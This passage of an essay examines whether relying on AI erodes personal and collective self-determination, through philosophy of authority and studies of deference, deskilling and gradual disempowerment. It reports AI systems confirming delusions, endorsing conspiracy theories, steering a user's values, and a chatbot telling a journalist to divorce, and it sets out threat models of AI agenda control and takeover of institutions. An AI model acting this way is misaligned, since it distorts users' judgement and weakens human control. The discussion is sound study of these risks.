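This defence works well for budgets and flights, but it requires that the person actually chooses, and Danaher concedes that completely automatic deference would be a serious problem. The loan officer never decided to stop judging applicants. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) objects to the advice that people should simply use AI well, arguing that its design pushes them towards passivity. A polished answer discourages questions, and an interface that hides its sources makes checking harder. *Safeguarding Autonomy* separates passive over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence or weariness, from forced over-reliance,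 where people must use a system to avoid exclusion. Danaher's point that nobody has to use an assistant does not hold for an employee whose manager requires it.

Even a free choice to delegate can be a poor one if the user can't judge the adviser. Suppose a retired teacher lets a chatbot invest his savings because it writes confidently and his friends all use it. He understands his reason for deferring, so he seems to satisfy Danaher's condition. But the chatbot would write just as confidently if its investment advice were bad, so its confidence is no evidence that the advice is good.

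The teacher doesn't need to understand finance to do better, because judging an adviser is often much easier than judging the advice. People find good doctors without knowing medicine by relying on licences, second opinions and results. If the teacher has nothing like this to go on, he is gambling. He might still be governing himself if he knows this and accepts it, but not if he has mistaken fluent writing for knowledge.

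Delegation is harder to defend when the adviser also changes what the user wants. Suppose the teacher asked for a comfortable retirement, and after a year of conversations he mainly wants to beat the market. When he reviews the arrangement he is delighted, because the portfolio does well by the standard he picked up from the chatbot. Danaher says that people's own judgement of whether a choice has made them happy is authoritative. But the chatbot has altered the teacher's judgement, so he can't rely on it to decide whether the alteration was good. Durkheim's argument doesn't cover the teacher either. As Rini explains, Durkheim had in mind citizens who help choose the goals a bureaucracy serves, and the teacher no longer chooses the goal.

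Prunkl points to a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Researchers can't establish this by watching what people do with an AI system, so Prunkl wants them to ask users whether they endorse their decisions after thinking them over. The teacher would have to consider how the conversations moved him from wanting comfort to wanting to win, and whether he is content with that. If he reflects on this with the same chatbot, his answer will be weak evidence of whether the desire is authentic.

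### Authority that serves a person's own reasons

Danaher defends the decision to defer. Raz's theory of authority offers a defence of deference itself, against the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who claimed that authority and moral autonomy are incompatible. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets the two positions against each other. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and defends what he calls the service conception of authority. It has two main conditions:

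1. The person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority guide her than if she did not.
2. On this matter, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

Suppose two business partners can't agree how to divide their company, and they ask an arbitrator to decide. If each partner then reweighs everything, treating the ruling as just one more consideration, the ruling won't settle the dispute. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's view that an authority's requirement is not to be added to the other reasons for acting but "should replace some of them".

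Reasoning similar to Raz's supports relying on a good adviser, although he was writing about commands that create duties and a chatbot's advice creates none. Suppose a well-tested system calculates insulin doses better than a patient can. She will probably serve her own wish to stay healthy better by following the system than by adjusting every dose by feel, so by deferring she follows her own reasons more faithfully.

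Critics say that Raz's account justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* examines two versions of this complaint. Himma objects that the theory sets no limits on which matters an authority may decide, but the essay rejects this because Raz does set some, if reluctantly. The essay finds more force in Scott Hershovitz's objection that the theory can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. The dictator may help people to act on their reasons, but they have no say in what he does. The same objection applies to a highly capable AI system that is accountable to nobody. The objection is weaker for a patient who can switch to another adviser than for one whose hospital has adopted the system for everybody.

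The theory also leaves a gap when the user can't judge the adviser. Its first condition concerns what would in fact happen if the user followed the adviser, so she can satisfy it by luck. Somebody who picks an excellent medical chatbot because she likes its name may do very well by obeying it, but she would have obeyed a dangerous one just as readily. Raz's condition can pick out an adviser worth following even if the user's own judgement had nothing to do with her following it.

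Raz's theory gives deference less support than it may seem to if the adviser shapes the user's aims. The first condition concerns reasons that *already* apply to her, so an adviser that persuades her to want something new doesn't meet it merely by helping her get it. The second condition rules out deference on some choices altogether. For example, most people would miss something if an expert picked their friends, even if the expert picked well.

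Raz's own view of hard choices further limits the case for deferring to an AI. On that view, the reasons of the woman choosing between law and the clarinet don't settle the choice, so no adviser can help her follow them better. An assistant could tell her what orchestras pay, but if she lets it choose, the theory can't justify her deference on the grounds that the assistant is more likely to find the right answer. The argument for deferring is therefore strongest for technical questions and weakest for major personal decisions.

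### Depending on others

Philosophers who hold relational theories of autonomy, many of them feminists, would say that much of this discussion makes dependence sound worse than it is. They criticise the ideal of a person who needs nobody. People learn to govern themselves through others' care and respect. Laitinen and Sahlgren explain that, on these theories, others' respect is part of what autonomy consists in, alongside a person's own capacities and her use of them. Stephen Darwall, whom Rini quotes, denies that acting on other people's legitimate demands is heteronomy, because a free and rational person can make the same demands of herself. If depending on others is compatible with self-government, it isn't obvious why depending on a machine should not be. A man who can't manage official forms may run more of his own life with an AI assistant that fills them in.

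According to relational theories, some kinds of dependence undermine autonomy. Some feminist philosophers discuss a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can overeat, because she has learned to think her needs matter less. Even if she endorses this on reflection, they doubt that her preference is autonomous. For them, a relationship's effect on autonomy depends on whether it supports or erodes a person's confidence in her own judgement.

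By that standard, a user who can't judge her AI adviser is worse off than someone who depends on a friend. She can learn a friend's prejudices over the years, criticize him for bad advice and see whether he is ashamed of it. An AI assistant has no friendship to lose, and its developer may change it just as she has got used to its faults.

Friends, parents and teachers also shape people's aims, and nobody thinks a love of music is fake because it came from a teacher. But a good teacher wants the pupil to manage alone eventually, much as Rini's good parent gives up authority as the child grows. A company that earns money whenever somebody consults its assistant has a reason to want users to stay dependent. It might not act on that reason, but users have little way of knowing whether it does.

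### A test for heteronomous reliance

A person can follow advice that she could never have worked out, and depend on it every day, and still govern herself if her own judgement controls the reliance. Four questions help to establish whether it does:

1. If there were good reason to stop following the system, would she recognise it and stop?
2. Does she have grounds for trusting the system on this kind of question that don't come from the system itself?
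3. Is the system helping with an aim she already has? If it supplied the aim, would she still endorse it after seeing how she came to hold it?
4. If she goes on like this, will she stay able to do what the other three questions require?

The first question is whether a person's deference to the system is responsive to reasons. People are poor at predicting what they would do, so it helps to ask when she last rejected the system's answer, and why. If she never has, she may have an excellent adviser, or she may have stopped checking. The fourth question concerns the habit of deferring. Here, losing a skill counts as heteronomy only if the person needs that skill to supervise her own reliance, though other losses may still be regrettable.

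A person can fail the test to a greater or lesser degree, and failing matters more when more is at stake. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from Charles Taylor, who thought that restricting someone's religion seriously limits their freedom, while making them stop at red lights hardly does. Similarly, someone who watches whatever film an assistant suggests may fail every question in the test without much harm to their autonomy.

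A driver who uses satellite navigation usually passes. She chose the destination, and she learns from every journey whether the directions are good. She fails the first question if she would follow the device into a river, as some drivers have. Her sense of direction may get worse, which matters if she drives an ambulance or enjoys exploring, but she doesn't need a good sense of direction to decide where to go or to notice that the road has ended. The result would be different if she let the device decide where she spends her weekends.

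A medical recommendation is a more mixed case. Suppose a system advises a man with early prostate cancer to have surgery instead of regular monitoring. He can't check the underlying medicine, but he can find out whether regulators have approved the system and whether a specialist agrees with it. If so, he can defer to it about the likely results of each option without losing autonomy. But surgery can cause incontinence and impotence, and monitoring means living with a cancer that might grow. How much he minds each of these is not a medical fact. If the system assumes an average patient's preferences and gives him a single answer, he may adopt somebody else's priorities without realising he had a choice. He should ask what the recommendation assumes about him, and whether it would change if he cared more about avoiding side effects than about removing all of the cancer. Few people face such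 a decision often enough for deferring to become a habit, but a doctor who consults the system every day has more reason to worry about the fourth question.

A woman who asks an assistant whether to leave her marriage has much less reason to rely on its answer. It has heard only her side, and it has no track record that could earn her trust, because nobody can count how often it has been right about marriages. She also has to decide what she wants from a marriage, so the assistant can't simply help her towards a settled aim. Its answer may also depend on how she asks. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should divorce his wife, but as Rini points out, it did so after he had repeatedly pressed it to speak as its hidden "shadow self". If the woman rephrases her question until the assistant tells her to leave, she is obeying her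 own mood that evening, which Kant would also call heteronomy.

She can still use the assistant without giving up the decision. It can explain what divorce would mean for her home and her children, or suggest questions she has been avoiding. If her husband is violent and she has come to think of this as normal, hearing from outside the marriage that she is in danger may help her recover her own judgement. The decision is still hers if she recognises the reasons for it as her own. If a friend later asks why she left, and she can say only that the assistant recommended it, the assistant made the decision, even if leaving was right.

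## Does using AI weaken people's judgement and skill?

People who could judge for themselves may defer to an AI because it has already given an answer. They may also lose the ability to judge, or never acquire it, because the AI has been doing the work. Researchers can measure deference by giving people an AI that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Measuring a loss of ability requires taking the AI away and comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never had the AI.

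Either effect can occur without the other. Someone like Maria can let an assistant decide about one job offer without getting worse at making decisions, and a doctor can lose a skill by relying on a system that is never wrong.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people's deference to AI with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of one's own reasoning.

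In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time.

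That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Those who worked alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. The effect on those who consulted it was probably larger, since this average includes puzzles that people solved without asking. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

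A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those people did worse overall, but their accuracy still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without rewards or feedback rejected 20%. Rewards and feedback can therefore make people more critical, but even the people who had both followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

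The main weakness of these experiments is that the chatbot was sabotaged. Ordinary chatbots usually solve short puzzles like these, so people who had learned to trust them had fairly good reason to, at least until they saw this one fail. Following its answers also doesn't prove that people had stopped thinking, since some may have read the explanation and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible.

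A few minutes of deferring to the chatbot also doesn't seem to have made people much worse at reasoning, though Shaw and Nave didn't design the experiments to look for a lasting loss. In the second and third experiments, everybody had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series. People who had no time limit, rewards or feedback solved 46.9% and 42.4% of these, close to the 45.8% for people who never had the chatbot. This is only a rough comparison, because the groups came from different places and some people met the unaided puzzle early.

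### Deference in real conversations

Some people now ask an AI about things they care about, such as what to say to a partner or whether a colleague has wronged them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic at the time.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Other Claude models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

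About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgement or personal decisions were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

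Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

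They found no case in which someone had actually taken on value judgements that were not their own. This is only weakly reassuring, because they relied on signs such as regret and resentment, which someone who has completely absorbed an assistant's values would have no reason to feel. The retired teacher who learned from a chatbot to want to beat the market, for example, would have seemed satisfied.

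The rates are also less exact than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could reach that figure while rating many moderate cases as severe. The study also has no comparison group. People have always asked friends to write difficult messages for them, and nobody knows how often they regret it. Because the study examined single conversations, it can't show whether anybody became less able to decide for themselves.

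Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that users' approval at the time is poor evidence that an assistant has left their judgement intact. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

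### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of a lasting loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and afterwards used it on some days but not on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience.

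Before the doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, that share fell to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients per thousand (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

If doctors did get worse, earlier trials may have exaggerated how much AI helps, because some may have compared AI with doctors whom it had already made less careful. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for both. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the patients also differed in other ways, and notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they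 find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after using AI than before.

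This trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group's examinations in the last phase also came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. The extra practice should have made the doctors better, which could hide a loss of skill. A count of larger polyps would also miss a decline in spotting small ones.

Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on. If doctors carry this habit into days without AI, they would miss more, but they might recover after a while without it, since they would have become less attentive rather than lost knowledge. The habit would still harm patients,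 because hospitals that buy such a tool usually mean to keep it.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it. In this study, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of years of extra practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

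### Learning less in the first place

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but students and junior staff may never acquire a skill if an AI does the task from the start.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a version that gave hints instead of answers.

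Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice. In the exam they scored 17% lower, about 5 points below the textbook group's average of 32 out of 100. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, but its mistakes seem a less likely explanation for the exam results. Its errors of logic, the most common kind, had no clear effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problems. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that wouldn't help a pupil who only copies the answer.

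Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so the trial shows that they learned less in a session, not that they lost an ability they already had. It also doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted until the end of the year. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 under a more careful title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Adults who already know a trade can miss out on learning in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant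 didn't make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
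| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the two who scored 86% may have been curious people who would have learned the library well anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which does little to encourage learning. At a real job, a programmer might use the same library for months and learn later what she missed on the first day. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer tools that write code without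 much discussion, because people using them don't have to think of a question.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, adds to the concern about schoolwork, according to FutureEd, but doesn't settle how much AI helps or hinders students' learning.

Evidence from Italy counts against lasting harm to skill. When the country temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code once they lost access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. If ChatGPT had already damaged the beginners' skills, their code should have got worse without it. But ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, which may be too short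 a time for skills to fade.

### Uses that helped people learn

An AI can also teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to solve mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. The difference in learning between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better tutor.

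This looks more favourable than the Turkish trial, where hints prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results. The comparison groups may explain some of the difference. The Turkish pupils without AI had their notes and a textbook, while Pardos and Bhandari's comparison group had no hints at all. Hints may well be more useful than no help, but no more useful than a decent textbook. Teachers had also supplied the Turkish hint-giving chatbot with correct solutions and common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot didn't have, so we can't tell from the trial exactly how much the hints themselves contributed.

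Other positive results are harder to weigh. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports benefits for high school students who did their English homework in interactive sessions with GPT-4. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and keen students may have been more likely to use the tutor.

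Some studies also examine how students manage their own learning, which matters more for self-determination than their knowledge of the subject. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students to regulate their own learning. The mentor was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee teachers who prepared for class with AI to trainees who prepared by reading. The AI group designed worse lessons but had a better attitude to learning. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they regulated their own learning, and they differed only marginally in their awareness of critical thinking.

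The evidence mostly supports giving hints rather than answers to people who are trying to learn something. It doesn't follow that a programmer who will never use Trio again should work through it by hand.

### Which of these abilities matter for self-determination

A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas without AI has lost some skill, but nothing suggests that she has become less able to run her own life. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, sense what she values or act on those values. The test for heteronomous reliance is similar, in that a lost skill matters if the person needs it to supervise her own reliance.

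By that test, the programmers' results are more worrying than the doctors'. The programmers did worst on finding errors, and someone who can't find errors in code can't tell when the assistant has made one. She may therefore keep relying on it when she shouldn't, whether she lost that skill or never had it. But this loss is within one field, and she could be unable to use Trio and still know exactly what she wants from her career.

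The Turkish pupils' mathematics is also a narrow skill, but their beliefs about it may matter more widely. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think that they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A pupil who feels that she is learning sees no reason to put the chatbot away before the next exam, even if it is hurting her. She may therefore fail the first question in the test, which is whether she would recognise a good reason to stop.

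Shaw and Nave's puzzles come closer to testing a general capacity, because in every part of life people need to stop and check an answer that sounds right. The results show that many people don't use this capacity when a chatbot is available, but not that they lose it. The effect of rewards and feedback suggests that people keep much of it. The puzzles also have correct answers that don't depend on the person, so the results can't show whether people defer to a chatbot as readily about what to value.

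The conversations with Claude do concern values, and they include the clearest examples of cognitive heteronomy in any of these studies. Some users asked permission for basic daily decisions and told Claude that it knew better than they did. Such cases were rare, and nobody knows what these people were like before they used AI. An assistant may have weakened their confidence in their own judgement, or they may have already lacked that confidence when they started asking an AI.

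So the studies with the strongest designs mostly measure narrow skills, and the one that comes closest to measuring self-government can't establish cause and didn't follow anyone over time. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey in which people who often used AI had weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI more, so the AI may not have been the cause. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many experiments, found that AI's effect did not vary significantly with how long the teaching lasted, but the teaching lasted only weeks or months, so this is little evidence about the effect of asking an assistant what to do for ten years.

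Fan argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) that nobody has shown AI to erode skill formation across a whole population, and that current data can't settle the question. AI companies can see what people ask for and what they get, but not whether they could now do the task alone. Experiments measure that better, but only for small groups and particular tasks. Fan proposes linking consenting users' usage records to independent tests of their ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own work.

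Such a study could show whether people become worse at programming or mathematics. It would be harder to test whether they become worse at making up their own minds, because questions like whether to take a job in another city have no correct answer to score against. Researchers could instead study how people decide. After participants had spent a year with or without an assistant, researchers could give them an unfamiliar personal choice and a recommendation that ignores something they had said they cared about, and see how many notice.

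## Can many small handovers cost a society its self-determination?

Even if everyone in such an experiment still judged as well as ever, their society could be losing its ability to run its own affairs. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) defines collective self-governance as both the capacity to decide together how to govern a community and the ongoing act of doing so. Many of these decisions are routine, and people can hand them over to AI a few at a time.

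Suppose a country has forty banks, and the loan officer's bank is the first to let an AI system decide who gets a loan. The bank saves money and makes fewer bad loans. The other banks have to match its interest rates, so they buy similar systems. Experienced loan officers retire and nobody trains new ones. Credit agencies supply data in a form that only software can use, and the regulator rewrites its reporting rules to fit the systems. Fifteen years later, a bank that wanted people to judge applicants again would have to train them from scratch, pay more for its data and explain itself to the regulator. By then the systems largely determine which towns get new shops and who can buy a home, though neither parliament nor any bank decided that they should.

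The argument behind this story has four premises:

1. Each handover is reasonable by itself for whoever makes it.
2. Each handover makes the next one cheaper or harder to refuse.
3. Nobody decides on the total.
4. Past some point, the total leaves people unable to change the rules they live under, or to regain that ability.

If all four premises are true, a society can lose its self-determination without anyone making an obvious mistake. The second and third premises are empirical. The first is partly empirical, because evidence can show whether the system lends better than the staff did, but it also assumes that a bank may reasonably ignore the effect on everybody else. The fourth matters most to the conclusion and has the least evidence. It combines a prediction with a judgement about how much influence people need to count as governing themselves.

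The second premise is easier to support. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, a post on the blog onepercentrule, reports that audits at the energy company AES used to take fourteen days and now take an hour. A rival would need a good reason to keep the fourteen-day audit. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer manufacturer that can buy robots and AI agents to do all its work faster. If its competitors buy them, the owner may have to do the same or close.

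Handovers can also build on each other without any competition. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community whose members need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances. A gardener who works out why her tomatoes failed can tell her neighbours. If an AI agent tells her what to do, she has less reason to find out, and the neighbours learn nothing from her. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. There is also a tipping point, a level of general knowledge that the community has to stay above. The mathematical model doesn't show where that point lies for any real community.

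### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, offer a way to measure the total. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a choice whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

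Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce people's collective agency.

The first is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. If the bank cuts its lending committee from five people to three, any two can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.

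The second is *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain a part in the decision. Suppose the bank keeps five votes but gives some of them to AI systems:

| Votes held by AI | Can humans decide without AI? | Can AI decide without humans? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, if any three of the five agree | No |
| 1 | Yes, if any three of the four agree | No |
| 2 | Only if all three agree | No |
| 3 | No | Yes, if all three systems agree |

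Each replacement changes one vote, but the third has a much larger effect than the first. If the three systems are copies of one model and always vote together, they win every time, and the two remaining humans cannot change any outcome. This matches the end state Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

The third route is *AI agenda control*, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide. The bank could keep five humans on the committee and have a system pick ten of 300 applications for them to discuss. In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest route because people don't know about the options they never see. Counting the committee's members would reveal no change. An analyst could count the filter as an extra member with a veto, but would first have to find out what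 it excluded.

A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors, and a human dictator forms one alone. So the measure has to include who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The coalition's existence also doesn't by itself show that people can't undo it. Boudreaux expects the loss to be irreversible for practical reasons: the AI systems would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but each needs evidence from outside the model.

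It is also hard to tell who really takes part in a decision, because people can be counted as approving something they never saw. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

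Boudreaux's proposed warning signs partly address this. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI has authority over. A falling override rate would be most worrying if the system's error rate stayed the same.

### Losing control without a machine gaining it

A court could lose control over its work even if human judges went on deciding every case. Chin and colleagues explain how, using ideas from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. They argue that people, organisations and whole societies need four things to set goals and reliably achieve them:

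- They must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*, which means enough capacity and enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs them.
- The goals of their parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough.

A heating system, for instance, lacks requisite variety if its boiler is too weak for a cold winter, however good its thermostat is.

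AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work. Suppose a court's experts can examine twenty suspicious recordings a month but receive two hundred. The judges keep all their powers but can no longer reliably find out what happened. No AI system has gained power over them, and the recordings may come from unconnected people using fairly simple tools. Chin and colleagues describe a similar problem at scientific journals, which receive more AI-generated papers than they can properly review. The RAND measures could miss both cases because the same people still make the decisions.

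A society can also lose variety by relying on too few systems. Forty banks with their own loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly refused by one bank may get a loan from another. If all forty use similar models, they may all wrongly refuse her for the same reason. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for providing businesses with access to language models in late 2025.

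AI can also affect which goals a society chooses. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Such influence doesn't show that a society has stopped setting its own goals, since newspapers influence politics too, but a few ranking systems can reach many people at once.

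This account explains well how control fails, but it counts a very wide range of things as failures. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose some control whenever they miss a train, and say that what matters is whether they can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction more formally, separating how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they keep meaningful influence or get it back. It says that dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough for permanent loss. The overwhelmed court has little influence this year but might recover next year with more staff, and the fourth premise requires a worse loss than that.

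### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect worse. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without human participation. A government funded by income tax needs people healthy and educated enough to work. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a company needs staff who won't leave.

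If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people satisfied. Citizens might still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on a government by striking or refusing to serve. The effects could also spread from one institution to another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could spend it lobbying for laws that suit them, and those laws could further reduce people's influence over the economy.

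The RAND model concerns who makes the decisions, while Kulveit and colleagues also consider why the people or systems in charge would care about everybody else. Their argument adds a possible explanation of the fourth premise, because people who had lost their economic importance would have little to bargain with if they wanted power back.

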